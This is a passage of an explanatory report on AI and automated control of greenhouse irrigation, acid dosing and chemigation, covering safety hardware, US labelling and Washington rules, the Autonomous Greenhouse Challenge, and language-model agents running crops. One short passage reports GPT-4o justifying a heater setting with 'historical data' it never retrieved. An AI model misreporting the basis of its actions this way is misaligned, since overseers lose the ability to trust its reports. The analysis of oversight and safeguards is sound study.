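Growers can also limit the acid pump's capacity so that a fault cannot cause a disaster. They put most of the acid in a fertiliser stock tank, where it enters the water in proportion to the fertiliser, and give the pH controller a smaller supply for fine adjustment. If the stock tank provides 1.3 meq/L and the pump can add at most another 0.4 meq/L, a stuck pH probe cannot cause the pH to fall below about 5.6. However, the main acid dose then depends on the EC probe, and if that reads too low, the controller adds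 more fertiliser and acid.

### Backflow into wells and public water

A runaway dose harms the crop while water flows normally. When the supply loses pressure, the flow can reverse and carry chemicals into the well or public supply that feeds the system, which is called backflow.

*Protect Your Water Supply from Agricultural Chemical Backflow* (Wilkinson and Stachecki, 1993) describes two cases. In a small Maryland town, a water pump failed and pressure fell in the main. Someone had left open a valve between the town's pipes and a tank of herbicide, and yellow liquid came out of taps. The state banned all use of the water except flushing toilets. In Pennsylvania, a pest control operator was diluting insecticide with a garden hose when a city worker cut into a nearby water main. The falling water siphoned insecticide into the pipes of an apartment complex. Repeated flushing failed, so the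 complex had to replace all its plumbing. Neither case caused permanent injury or involved an automated irrigation system.

The pump that injects chemicals into an irrigation system can keep running after the water has stopped. LibreTexts' *Backflow Prevention and Other Safety Devices*, a textbook chapter, describes this as probably the worst case, because concentrated chemical can flow straight to the water source. It cites a 130-acre sprinkler system in which a full supply tank held over 400 times as much pesticide as the diluted mixture in the sprinkler pipe.

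Nebraska Extension's *Using Chemigation Safely and Effectively* (2026), a training manual, describes the hardware that prevents this. Suppose a well pump fails during fertigation:

- An interlock stops the injection pump, so no more chemical enters the pipe.
- A spring-loaded check valve between the well pump and the injection point closes before the water can run backwards.
- A vacuum relief valve lets air into the pipe, which prevents the falling water from siphoning the mixture past the check valve.
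- A low-pressure drain opens at the bottom of the pipe. If the check valve leaks, the drain carries the leak to a point at least 20 feet (6 m) from the well.
- A second check valve, on the chemical line, needs a pressure of 10 psi (69 kPa) to open, so the stock tank cannot empty into the pipe by gravity.

The interlock alone is not enough, as LibreTexts points out, because a tank can still drain downhill after the injection pump stops. The chemical-line valve also protects against the injection pump stopping while the well pump runs. Without the valve, irrigation water could then push back through the tank and spill chemical onto the ground. For electric systems, Nebraska Extension recommends wiring the water pump, irrigation equipment and injection pump so that all three stop if any one fails.

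Public water supplies need stronger protection. One option is a device with two check valves and, between them, a relief valve that dumps water if either check valve fails. Another is an air gap, an open drop between the supply pipe and a tank. This protection matters especially for greenhouses because many connect dosing equipment to drinking water, according to the Washington State Department of Agriculture's *Cross-connection Regulation under Chemigation and Fertigation*.

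Check valves and drains work the same way whether a person, a timer or an AI started the pump. But an AI that waters in many short bursts would make them close more often, which could add wear. The valves, drains and interlock also don't measure pH. In the runaway example, the water keeps flowing, so the interlock lets the injection continue and the acid reaches the plants.

### What the pesticide label requires

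In the United States, the main federal rules on chemical injection are on pesticide labels. Federal rules define chemigation as applying pesticides through irrigation systems. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out the label wording in *PRN 87-1* (1987), a notice to pesticide makers. Products that makers wanted farmers to apply through irrigation had to carry the new instructions, and the rest had to carry a prohibition on chemigation. The labels have the force of law, so a farmer who ignores them can be prosecuted.

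For drip irrigation, the label requires the check valves, vacuum relief and low-pressure drain described above. It also requires a normally closed valve on the chemical supply, a metering pump, an interlock that stops injection when the water pump stops, and a pressure switch that stops the water pump when pressure drops too low to apply the chemical evenly. In 1989, EPA approved alternatives to some of these devices.

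The labels also make a person responsible for shutting the system down, even though software can stop a pump faster. Someone "knowledgeable of the chemigation system and responsible for its operation", or someone working under that person's supervision, "shall shut the system down and make necessary adjustments should the need arise".

EPA has considered replacing the 1987 notice. Its *Chemigation* (2008), a paper issued for public comment, acknowledged that the equipment list had become rigid. Manufacturers kept copying the 1987 text, which listed some surface irrigation devices that were not commercially available and omitted newer equipment. The proposed wording would have let the states choose the devices. It kept the requirement for a knowledgeable person almost unchanged, with "must" in place of "shall". EPA's *Pesticide Labeling Questions & Answers* still describes the 1987 notice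 as under review, and Nebraska Extension's 2026 manual still teaches it, along with the 1989 alternatives.

### Fertiliser and acid under state rules

The EPA notice does not cover fertiliser, and according to LibreTexts, the federal pesticide law does not regulate fertigation. A greenhouse that injects only fertiliser therefore has no federal pesticide label to follow, although the hazard to a well is similar. Many states regulate the injection of both fertiliser and pesticides. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Chemigation Program* protects water from both, and 23 local districts inspect the equipment.

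Washington State applies most of the same hardware rules to pesticide and fertigation systems but sets different requirements for the people who run them. Under the Washington State Department of Agriculture's *WSR 25-22-066* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025, only a certified applicator or someone under that person's direct supervision may start, operate, monitor or shut down a pesticide system. The text does not address software that decides by itself when to start injecting, but such software would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Fertigation has no equivalent licence requirement, but the rule makes the operator responsible for safe application.

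The same rules forbid anyone to act as a "human interlock" for pesticides. A knowledgeable person may act as one during fertigation, but only if they stay on site, watch continuously and are ready to stop the application immediately.

Acid is harder to classify because Washington's definitions do not mention it by name. The state counts "system maintenance compounds" as chemigation, so acid used to clean clogged drippers could come under the stricter rules. The same acid in the plants' daily feed might count as part of fertigation.

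Washington also requires metering devices that can stop once they have delivered a preset quantity. This would limit an overdose but not prevent it. Suppose a watering uses 10,000 litres and needs 15,000 meq of acid, and the device is set to stop at that amount. If it doses at twice the correct rate, it stops after 5,000 litres, all of which have already gone to the crop at about pH 3.

### Whether remote supervision is enough

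The federal label sentence doesn't specify how close the responsible person must be or how quickly they must respond. Someone at home could meet its wording with a phone that shows when something is wrong and can stop the system. But the label's "necessary adjustments" may have to be made by hand. Nebraska Extension lists burst hoses, failed clamps and leaking connections among the most frequent causes of chemical spills. If a hose splits below a full tank, the chemical can keep draining after the pump is stopped remotely.

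Washington now explicitly accepts remote supervision. Its earlier rule, *What is an appropriate monitoring schedule?* (Washington Administrative Code, 2001), required a certified applicator, or someone under that person's direct supervision, to inspect a pesticide application at least every four hours. The 2025 rules keep that requirement and add a 24-hour interval for fertigation, but they allow remote monitoring to replace the routine visits in both cases. The system must report the chemical's flow rate at least once per interval, alert the responsible person to any power failure, shutdown or other fault, and let that person stop the equipment remotely. Someone must still watch continuously whenever drift or runoff could reach homes, roads, waterways or other sensitive areas. A stricter pesticide label overrides the state's intervals.

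The federal wording is best read as allowing remote supervision if a particular person is on call, understands the system and can stop it. A log that nobody opens until morning would not be enough. A system that meets Washington's conditions could still miss the stuck pH probe, and the grower could lose the crop in one watering. The required flow report might arrive a day later, and the fault alert works only if the equipment detects the fault.

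When that happens, the certified applicator or the fertigation operator is responsible under Washington's rules, and penalties include fines and loss of a licence. Whether the software's maker must also pay depends on product liability law.

### Incidents and tests involving AI

No known public report traces a dosing or backflow accident to AI. That is weak evidence of safety, because accidents of any kind are poorly documented. When the EPA wrote its 1987 notice, it had received only "very limited accounts" of contamination or injury from chemigation, all indirect. Nebraska requires operators to report actual or suspected accidents such as spills within 24 hours, but a crop ruined by acid inside a greenhouse may leave no spill to report. Documented fertiliser or acid overdoses with a stated financial loss are hard to find, even for ordinary controllers.

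No published trial from 2025 or 2026 also appears to have tested an AI controlling acid dosing while researchers made a pH probe fail. *Internet of Things-Based Smart Precision Farming in Soilless Agriculture* (2025), a review, cites projects on automatic pH control and a neural network that predicts pH and EC in hydroponics. Predicting a value is much safer than controlling an acid pump. Researchers could test dosing without a crop by running the unit into a waste tank, freezing the probe's signal partway through a watering and measuring how much acid went in before something stopped the pump.

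## The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge: AI and growers compared on real crops

AI has controlled the climate and watering of real greenhouse crops for months at a time, though acid dosing by AI remains largely untested. Much of the evidence comes from the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition that Wageningen University & Research (WUR) has held four times at its research greenhouses in Bleiswijk, the Netherlands. Each team controls one compartment remotely and tries to make the most profit from its crop. The organisers have left less room for manual adjustment each time, according to data scientist Stef Maree in WUR's *Greenhouse competition*.

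| Edition | Crop | People's role in the AI compartments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cucumber, 4 months | Teams could intervene, but autonomy earned points | One of five AI teams beat the growers |
| 2019–20 | Cherry tomato, 6 months | People took part in every team's decisions | All five AI teams beat the growers |
| 2022 | Lettuce, two crops | The rules allowed no human interference | Team Koala made the highest profit |
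| 2024 | Dwarf tomato, 10 to 11 weeks | Teams lost access after 12 days, except in emergencies | All six algorithms made a profit |

The first two editions give the clearest comparison with growers. In 2022, teams tested their algorithms on one lettuce crop and competed on a second, according to HortiBiz's *Automonous Greenhouse Challenge nearing final stages* (2022). HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that Koala, an American team, won without LED lighting. In 2024, WUR's own researchers entered a sixth compartment as a reference, but an algorithm controlled that one too. WUR's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* page announces a fifth edition for 2026.

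### From algorithm to climate computer

In the 2018, 2019–20 and 2024 editions, each compartment covered 96 m². It had heating pipes, roof vents, lamps, drip irrigation, a fogging system and a supply of carbon dioxide (CO₂), which helps plants grow. It also had two movable screens, one to save energy and one to block light.

Sensor readings reach a team's algorithm through an online platform called LetsGrow, which updates them every five minutes. The algorithm calculates new setpoints and sends them back through LetsGrow to an ordinary climate computer, which operates the equipment. For example, the climate computer warms the pipes when the air falls below a heating setpoint of 18 °C and opens the vents when it rises above a ventilation setpoint of 24 °C.

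This arrangement leaves the fastest reactions to the climate computer, so on a hot afternoon a late setpoint from the AI does less harm than a late vent command would. Teams could bypass part of it, though. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes how Automatoes, the winner of the 2019–20 edition, controlled the position of the vents directly instead of setting a ventilation temperature. That gives finer control, but if the algorithm stops sending commands, the vents could stay where they are because the climate computer has no ventilation temperature to act on.

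Ordinary equipment also limited what an algorithm could do. Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* that the climate computer could slow setpoint changes so that vents and screens did not open and close too quickly. Each watering lasted one minute and delivered 20 ml per pot. The algorithm chose only the interval between waterings, so a bad command could mistime them but not lengthen them.

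No team's AI ran the fertiliser injection pumps. In the first two editions, teams sent requests to change the recipe, EC or pH, and a central fertigation computer mixed the solution. In 2024, the organisers set one fixed recipe for all teams.

Staff did all the work on the plants, including pruning and harvesting. In the first two editions they also measured growth and sent the teams the results. In 2024 they moved the pots apart and harvested when the software sent the instruction, but they also inspected the greenhouse regularly and did maintenance when they noticed a problem. Maree and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous greenhouse would need to include these checks in its control loop.

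### How the AI teams did against growers

In the first two editions, profit counted for 50% of a team's score and efficient use of resources for 20%. A jury awarded the remaining 30% for the algorithm, including its ability to run without manual intervention. The table ranks the compartments by net profit alone.

| 2018, cucumber | Profit (€/m²) | 2019–20, cherry tomato | Profit (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
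| Sonoma | 24.78 | Automatoes | 6.86 |
| Growers | 21.18 | AiCU | 6.27 |
| iGrow | 20.03 | DIGILOG | 3.59 |
| The Croperators | 17.15 | IUA.CAAS | 3.35 |
| AiCU | 15.10 | The Automators | 3.19 |
| deep_greens | 7.38 | Growers | 3.10 |

In 2018, three commercial growers managed the comparison compartment by hand, with the help of a climate computer. The Sonoma team made 17% more profit than they did. Kenneth Tran, who led Sonoma and later founded Koidra, also reports in Greenhouse Grower's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge Winner on the Power of Artificial Intelligence* that the team's yield was 6% higher.

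Sonoma's advantage came mainly from using more artificial light. The growers used little at first because they thought this would prepare the plants better for autumn. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues calculate in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the growers would have earned more with Sonoma's lighting. But the growers got more cucumber from each unit of light for most of the season, and fewer of their young fruits died. The competition was too short for Sonoma's software to keep learning, so the team relied on a policy that experts had written by hand.

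The result also depends on the price of electricity. Sonoma spent €10.97 per square metre on electricity and the growers spent €8.89. If electricity had cost about 2.7 times as much and nobody had changed strategy, the two would have made the same profit. Prices can change by that much. The competition charged €0.04 to €0.08 per kilowatt-hour in 2019–20 and €0.20 to €0.30 in 2024.

In 2019–20, Automatoes and AiCU each made more than twice the growers' profit, while the other three teams made only slightly more than the growers. The Automators' lead was €0.09 per square metre, or about €9 for a whole compartment. Each team had only one compartment, so ordinary differences between compartments or plants could easily explain a lead that small. The two large leads are more convincing, though nobody repeated them either.

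The growers also lost an advantage partway through the challenge. WUR's *Artificial intelligence beats grower in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 2019/2020* (2020) reports that they could enter their compartment until the COVID-19 outbreak and then relied largely on contact with a WUR grower on site.

High costs hurt the growers more than a poor harvest did. They used 33 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with 12.9 for Automatoes. Near the end, they also increased the number of stems from four to eight per square metre to get more fruit. The competition charged €0.0085 per stem per day for labour, so four extra stems for six weeks cost about €1.40 per square metre, which was more than the extra fruit earned.

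Every AI team in the 2019–20 challenge still had people involved in its decisions. The result is often described as AI beating growers, but it is better evidence that software can help growers than that it can replace them.

### Lost connections, missing water and late harvests

The team deep_greens made the lowest profit in the 2018 edition. In October, the remote connection to its AI developed problems, and its cucumbers received very little water for several days. *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence* (Hemming, Righini and colleagues, 2020) attributes the low irrigation to the connection problems. The harvest fell and never caught up. Per square metre, the team also spent about €2 more on heating than the growers, but most of the difference in profit came from earning €12 less.

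By 2024, teams had prepared better for lost connections. Some wrote setpoints for the next few days, so the climate computer still had settings to follow if new commands failed to arrive. All six algorithms ran for more than two months without crashing, and their fallbacks handled delayed data and lost sensor connections.

The rules that year made it harder to recover. From 15 September, teams could not change their software or visit the greenhouse. They could only watch a public dashboard showing the last two days of data and ask the organisers to intervene. The organisers agreed only if the whole crop was at risk or something outside the team's control had affected it. Each intervention brought a penalty of €0.10 per pot.

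Trigger needed help when its irrigation stopped completely. Its algorithm used the readings from a weighing scale to decide when to water. The team had told staff how many pots to put on the scale each time they moved the plants apart, but the algorithm still handled the changes wrongly. The scale may have been accurate. Software set for three pots would count the weight of a fourth as water. Comparing two scales would not catch this mistake if both held the wrong number of pots, but a minimum daily amount of water would have kept the plants alive.

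All the algorithms also harvested too late. Maree and colleagues estimate that each crop should have been harvested 5 to 11 days earlier, which would have raised daily profit by 17% for IDEAS, the winner, and by 50% for MuGrow. Part of the problem was that the camera viewed the plants from above, so leaves hid many of the lower fruits.

The scoring also encouraged delay. A plant was worth nothing if less than a third of its fruit was ripe, while each extra day added only a small cost. Harvesting a little late was therefore a sensible precaution, but the teams harvested when at least three-quarters of the fruit was red.

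IDEAS made a profit of €0.34 per square metre per day, almost twice as much as second-placed MuGrow, mainly by keeping its plants close together. By the time staff moved them apart on 20 October, the plants were so tangled that they were hard to separate. The profit calculation left out harvesting and general labour costs. It also valued the plants by their ripe fruit, although buyers normally want dwarf tomatoes partly for their looks. An algorithm can score highly on this kind of measure while leaving the grower with plants that are hard to handle or sell.

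### Putting a limit on bad climate

A program trained to maximize profit may allow some bad hours for the crop if preventing them costs too much. The reward for DRLIC, the almond irrigation controller, included a fixed penalty for dry soil. A program with too small a penalty allows the damage, while too large a penalty makes it overcautious. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit separate from the program's goal.

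Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a simulated lettuce greenhouse, using 40 days of winter weather recorded in Bleiswijk. Every half hour, the controller set the heating, ventilation and CO₂ supply. Profit was the value of the lettuce's growth minus the cost of heating and CO₂.

The limit applied to "violations", the times when the greenhouse was outside its acceptable range. Temperature had to stay between 10 and 20 °C, humidity at or below 80%, and CO₂ between 500 and 1,600 parts per million (ppm). Each half hour added the following amount to a running total:

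violation = 0.003 × °C too cold + 0.005 × °C too hot + 0.0007 × percentage points too humid + 0.00005 × ppm of CO₂ outside the range

Liu and colleagues set a limit of 0.7 on the expected total. During training, the program tried to maximise this score:

score = profit − λ × violation

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. After every four simulated growing periods, the training procedure updated it:

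new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (violation total − 0.7)

If the total was 0.9, λ rose by 0.002, so later violations were penalized slightly more. If the total was below 0.7, λ fell and the program could give more weight to profit.

The table compares a fixed penalty with two versions of the constrained controller. The second version also had a different type of neural network and extra inputs for the time of day.

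| Controller | Profit (€/m²) | Violation total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3.78 ± 0.15 | 0.858 ± 0.027 |
| Limit only | 3.54 ± 0.06 | 0.695 ± 0.026 |
| Limit, new network and time inputs | 3.89 ± 0.15 | 0.698 ± 0.029 |

The limit alone cut violations by 19% but reduced profit by 6%, which the other two changes recovered. The full controller made 2.9% more than the fixed-penalty version, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The reduction in violations is much clearer, though it came more from humidity than from temperature violations, which fell by only 9%. The simulation also gave the controller a perfect six-hour weather forecast, which no real greenhouse has.

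The controller can meet its limit and still lose a crop in one night. Suppose the air stays at −5 °C for six hours, cold enough to freeze the lettuce and possibly kill it. The temperature is 15 °C below the minimum for 12 half-hour steps, which adds 12 × 15 × 0.003 = 0.54 to the total, still under the 0.7 limit. Air half a degree too cold for seven and a half days adds the same amount but would do far less harm.

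Rare disasters count even less because the limit applies to an average over many growing periods. If the freeze happens in one period out of ten, it adds only 0.054 to the average. A controller whose other violations average 0.63 could therefore lose one crop in ten and stay within the limit.

The published formula also reduces the weight of later violations by 2% every half hour. Taken literally, a freeze on the eighth night counts about a thousandth as much as one on the first. (The examples above leave out this discount.)

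Protecting the crop from a lethally cold night requires a rule that applies at every moment. Liu and colleagues mention safety filters that check each action, but note that these typically need a very accurate model of the greenhouse. A simple frost thermostat needs no such model and can turn on the heating at 5 °C whatever the AI has chosen. A separate temperature alarm can warn the grower if the heating fails.

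### When to overrule the AI

The Challenge produced only a few examples of people correcting an AI, and no edition ran the same algorithm with and without a grower's corrections. Still, the examples suggest that overruling the AI makes most sense when someone can see a danger the software has missed.

Restarting Trigger's irrigation was an easy decision because an unnecessary watering would have added only 20 ml to each pot, while doing nothing could have killed the crop. The Croperators faced a less obvious decision in 2018, when small spots of fungal disease appeared in their compartment. A person had to decide what to do because the algorithms had no automatic data on disease. The team followed advice to lower the humidity by turning off the fogging, opening the vents and keeping the heating pipes warm, and their heating use rose steeply. Nobody knows how far the disease would have spread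 without these changes.

Human caution can also reduce profit when it replaces the software's judgement about costs and yields. In 2024, several teams limited their algorithms because they did not fully trust them. HortiDaily's *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that MuGrow's restriction on its lighting algorithm led to excess light use, even when other signals showed that the crop did not need it. AgriFusion kept its plants further apart because it feared pests, and its captain later said the team would have packed them more closely if it had known how well pest control worked. The growers made a similar mistake without AI in 2020, when their extra tomato stems produced more fruit but less profit.

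Correcting an algorithm can help even when the reason for the correction is doubtful. The Tomatonuts team asked to harvest about ten days earlier than its algorithm had planned because the team was worried about whiteflies. WUR's pest experts did not consider the insects a serious risk, but the crop was already overdue, so harvesting earlier probably saved money. At the team's average cost of about €0.011 per pot per day, waiting ten more days would have cost about €0.11 per pot, most of its €0.14 profit.

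The €0.10 penalty would have cancelled almost all of that saving. Penalties and bonus points for good pest-control decisions also affected the final ranking, according to WUR's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025). AgriFusion had the fourth-highest profit among the five competing teams but finished second.

Charging for interventions makes sense in a competition that rewards autonomy, but in a commercial greenhouse it would discourage people from acting when the crop is in danger. A grower should be able to restart irrigation or open a vent immediately, without entering a reason in the software first. There is usually time to compare the expected costs before changing the lighting, plant spacing or harvest date. Tran recommends that growers choose software that lets them switch between manual control, recommendations and autopilot at any time.

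## Language-model agents in charge of crops

The Challenge teams wrote their software for one crop in one type of greenhouse. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and reason in ordinary language, and it does not have to be built for a particular crop or greenhouse. A surrounding program, called a harness, sends the model sensor readings and plain-English instructions, then carries out the commands it writes back. Developers call a model used this way an agent. One agent grew a tomato plant in Idaho, but the longest tests that included a comparison took place in simulators.

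### A tomato plant run by Claude

Martin DeVido, a web developer in Boise, gave Anthropic's model Claude control of a grow tent with one tomato plant, named Sol. The experiment ran for 100 days, from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026, according to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, a web page that retells the project. Claude received camera images and readings of air temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, soil moisture and the difference between air and leaf temperature. It could switch on and off a grow light, a heat mat, two fans, a water pump and a humidifier.

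Every 15 to 30 minutes, Claude read the sensors and decided which devices to run. A screenshot in a blog post from the time, dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, shows Claude checking two soil probes before giving 200 ml of water. By the last day the plant was using 2,200 ml, about eleven waterings of that size.

DeVido made it a rule not to water the plant or switch on the light himself, but Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* reports that he plants the seedlings. The plant produced six to eight ripe tomatoes.

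A hundred days at that pace is 4,800 to 9,600 decisions, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *CLAUDE + SOL*, a post by @d33v33d0, describes DeVido's solution. At the end of each cycle, Claude used a "sleep" tool to set the time until the next one and summarise what it had observed and done. The harness kept the summary and deleted everything else from that cycle.

Passing only a summary to the next cycle saves space, but the agent then remembers only what it wrote down. If Claude watered the plant and left that out of the summary, in the next cycle it could detect the watering only from the soil probes. A pump log that the harness writes automatically would be safer.

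### What failed and what restored it

About a month into the experiment, the equipment in the tent shut down. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* reports that the failure stopped the lighting, heating and airflow. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the event page for a talk by DeVido, dates the shutdown to day 30, while the web retelling dates it to day 34. The retelling traces it to a recursion error in the Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. In such an error, code keeps calling itself, usually until it runs out of memory.

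Claude went offline too. When it came back, every device was off and the plant was wilting. Claude turned on the light, heat mat and fan and gave the plant extra water. Vedhathiri reports in *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support* that the leaves recovered within minutes.

The outage probably lasted much longer. In its closing journal, Claude mentions 14 hours of darkness when the system went down, and the retelling treats this as the same crisis. At one decision every half hour, that is 28 missed decisions. The plant survived partly because the soil in its pot held a reserve of water, which a nutrient film system lacks.

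Claude switched the devices back on, but only after something else had got the control system running again. Anthropic's event page mentions a "guardian daemon" for recovery, which is a background program separate from Claude. Such programs typically check whether other software is still responding and restart it if not. It's unclear whether this one restarted the control system or DeVido stepped in, and he may have added the program only after the crash.

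An agent that has lost its connection cannot rescue a crop. A mechanical timer wired independently of the Arduino would have kept the plant's light running on schedule without any AI.

Sol shows that a language model can keep a plant alive until harvest, but not how often it would succeed. An agent that killed half its plants would still have a 50% chance of keeping the first one alive. DeVido also didn't grow a second plant for comparison using a timer and a simple moisture threshold, and that plant might have grown just as well.

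In an announcement reposted by OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, DeVido describes a follow-up project with four pods, each holding one plant and run by a separate AI agent. Another agent compares their reports. Three pods test different carbon dioxide treatments, and the fourth is a control without added carbon dioxide. Because an agent runs the control pod too, this trial can't compare AI with ordinary automation either. DeVido calls it a pilot meant partly to find out what breaks, and plans a larger trial with 12 tents.

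### Other tests on real equipment

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by having it run the heater and fan in a small greenhouse (50 × 50 × 60 cm) containing a live plant. The model followed a changing target temperature reasonably well with only a written prompt. Access to past data or a prediction tool changed how the model used the heater but didn't reliably make it more accurate.

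When prompted to save energy by using the fan as little as possible, the versions with prediction tools ran the fan less but fell further behind whenever the target temperature dropped, because the fan was the main way to cool the box.

In one case the researchers asked GPT-4o to raise the box from 28.4 °C to 31 °C, using records from an earlier experiment. The database query failed, but GPT-4o still set the heater to 75% and turned the fan on. Its explanation cited "historical data" that it had never retrieved. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the log of retrieved evidence quickly exposes the failure, but this only helps if someone reads the log.

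An execution guard that checks only whether a command is within the allowed range would not catch this error, because 75% is a normal heater setting. The guard would also have to check that the query returned data and, if it didn't, hand control to an ordinary thermostat.

The same researchers compared three kinds of controller on this equipment in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025). They found that model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next steps from a model of the greenhouse, was robust and predictable. They thought the language model's strength was that people could state goals in ordinary words, especially when it also had prediction tools. Model predictive control therefore seems the safer choice for holding a temperature.

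More recent hardware projects are mostly hobby work. *The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026), a personal blog, describes Claude running every 15 minutes on a small computer to read sensors, check actuators and log trends, and reviews its first 17 hours running unattended. *An Interactive Tomato Farm Overseen By AI* (Bos, 2026) describes Gerd Nicolay's project, in which four models decide together how to care for tomato plants. Visitors to the project's website can suggest actions to the models, which is harmless with a few tomatoes but would be a security risk on a farm. Neither project compares its agents with a simpler controller.

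Academic work from late 2026 still relies heavily on simulation. *AgriSense* (2026) places a language model in a virtual greenhouse, where it can interpret images but has no direct access to safety-critical actuators. *Mimir* likewise never lets its language model send commands directly to the valve.

### A simulated wheat season

A field crop is harder to manage than a tent because the agent must control water and fertiliser for months before the harvest. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on this problem in a crop simulator over a 241-day wheat season, without training the model for the task.

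Each day, the system could do nothing, irrigate, or apply one of three nutrients: nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium. It reached a decision through a chain of programs, four of which used the language model:

1. Six fixed programs turn the simulator's readings into short reports.
2. A manager agent combines the reports into one summary.
3. A decision agent chooses an action and an amount.
4. A revision agent reviews the amount.
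5. A fixed safety guard checks that the command is valid and within set limits.
6. Another program carries out the action.
7. A reflection agent compares the result with what the others expected and sends them feedback for the next day.

No person approves anything in this chain. The four language-model agents made 964 calls in a season, one each per day.

Kaushik and colleagues ran the system in South Dakota with the weather of 2000, and at coordinates in southern Belgium with the weather of 1984 and a different soil. They compared the system with an untreated season, a fixed schedule, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning on the South Dakota conditions. The table compares the language-model system with the trained controller.

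| | South Dakota: language model | South Dakota: trained controller | Belgium: language model | Belgium: trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg/ha) | 4,152 | 5,976 | 6,519 | 110 |
| Irrigation (mm) | 210 | 1,410 | 285 | 1,130 |
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 68 | 554 | 98 | 632 |
| Phosphorus (kg/ha) | 12 | 142 | 16 | 170 |
| Potassium (kg/ha) | 72 | 258 | 100 | 360 |

In South Dakota, the language-model system produced 69% of the trained controller's yield with 15% of the water and 12% of the nitrogen. In Belgium, the trained controller lost almost the whole crop while the language-model system did well.

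That collapse is partly due to how the comparison was set up. The controller trained on one location and one year's weather, whereas DRLIC, the almond controller, trained on nine years. A controller trained on varied weather and soils would probably have coped better with the move. This one also used a lot of water and fertiliser even in South Dakota, where it was trained, so it is not difficult to use less. The largest single irrigation was 20 mm and the largest dose of a nutrient was 8 kg/ha, so its totals there mean it irrigated or fertilised on at least 192 of the 241 days.

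The weather and soil changed only between seasons. The test therefore shows that the language-model system could start work in a new place without retraining, but not how it would respond if conditions changed during a season. Kaushik and colleagues didn't test it with a faulty sensor. They plan to try it on real plants next.

### A reviewer that can't cancel

The revision agent is the only language-model agent that checks an action before it happens. It can approve, raise or lower the amount, but it cannot change the type of action or cancel it. Suppose the soil is already at field capacity and the decision agent wrongly orders 20 mm of irrigation. The revision agent can reduce this to 5 mm, the smallest amount allowed, but that still sends 50 m³ of water per hectare below the roots. If this happens every day for a month, 150 mm drains away.

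The safety guard would not necessarily help. It blocks invalid amounts and badly formed commands, and 5 mm of irrigation is neither.

This arrangement is awkward. In one example of feedback in the paper, the reflection agent tells the revision agent to "reject irrigation while soil moisture is adequate", but the revision agent has no power to reject it. The decision agent would have to learn the same rule and choose a different action the next day.

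Kaushik and colleagues let the revision agent correct amounts but not override the original choice. This makes some sense, since an overcautious reviewer could keep cancelling water that the crop needs. In field soil, however, wrongly applying water or nitrogen is more serious than wrongly cancelling an irrigation. The system can order a cancelled irrigation again the next day, usually before the crop suffers, but nobody can take water or nitrogen back out of the soil. A reviewer with the power to cancel would therefore be safer for a field crop, perhaps with a rule that a person must look at the field after two or three cancellations in a row.

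Even then, a check by the same model is less useful than it seems, because all four agents use GPT-5.6 Luna and rely on the same readings. They may share a mistake, just as two pH probes can share a calibration error. Kaushik and colleagues did not report a season without the revision agent, so it's unclear how much that agent contributed.

### SlowLab: a year of experiments

The wheat system could adjust its plans every day, but in *SlowLab* (2026), Ningpei Ding and Zai Wen Feng of Huazhong Agricultural University tested agents on decisions that lasted half a year. Each agent ran four simulated greenhouse compartments of 96 m² for a year, on 48 sites with different crop varieties and buildings. The agents weren't told how the sites differed and had to find out by growing crops.

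The agent chose six settings for each crop, including day and night temperatures and hours of artificial light. These settings stayed fixed for 180 days. The agent could end a crop early, but then it lost everything in that compartment. The latest planting date was day 183, which left time for about two rounds of crops. At the end of the year, the agent recommended one set of settings, and the simulator scored them by the profit they would make in the weather of three other years.

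Ding and Feng compared three low-cost language models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash) with a numerical optimiser that fits a statistical model to past results and tries new settings near the best ones so far. The optimiser had an advantage because it started from a standard grower setting that the language models did not receive, and it used a statistical model that Ding and Feng had already fitted to other simulated sites.

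The optimiser's final settings made €33.62 per square metre, compared with €29.34 for the standard grower setting, which required no experiments. After a year of experiments, the language models' settings made between €28.02 and €29.62, roughly the same as the standard setting. This was €3.99 to €5.60 per square metre less than the optimiser's settings made, or about €380 to €540 less for each crop in one compartment.

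Before planting anything, each model also recommended settings based only on the task description. Comparing these recommendations with the final results splits the gap into two parts.

| Model | Worse starting point (€/m²) | Less improvement during the year (€/m²) | Total gap (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.98 | 1.63 | 5.60 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 2.48 | 2.23 | 4.71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.01 | 3.99 |

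(Rounding explains differences of €0.01.) Giving DeepSeek the standard grower setting might close much of its gap. GLM started almost level with the optimiser but learned much less from its crops.

The models' weakness was more likely in choosing which experiments to run than in interpreting the results. When Ding and Feng gave the same evidence to the other models and to the optimiser's own analysis, the new recommendations were not significantly better.

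### Why the readings didn't help

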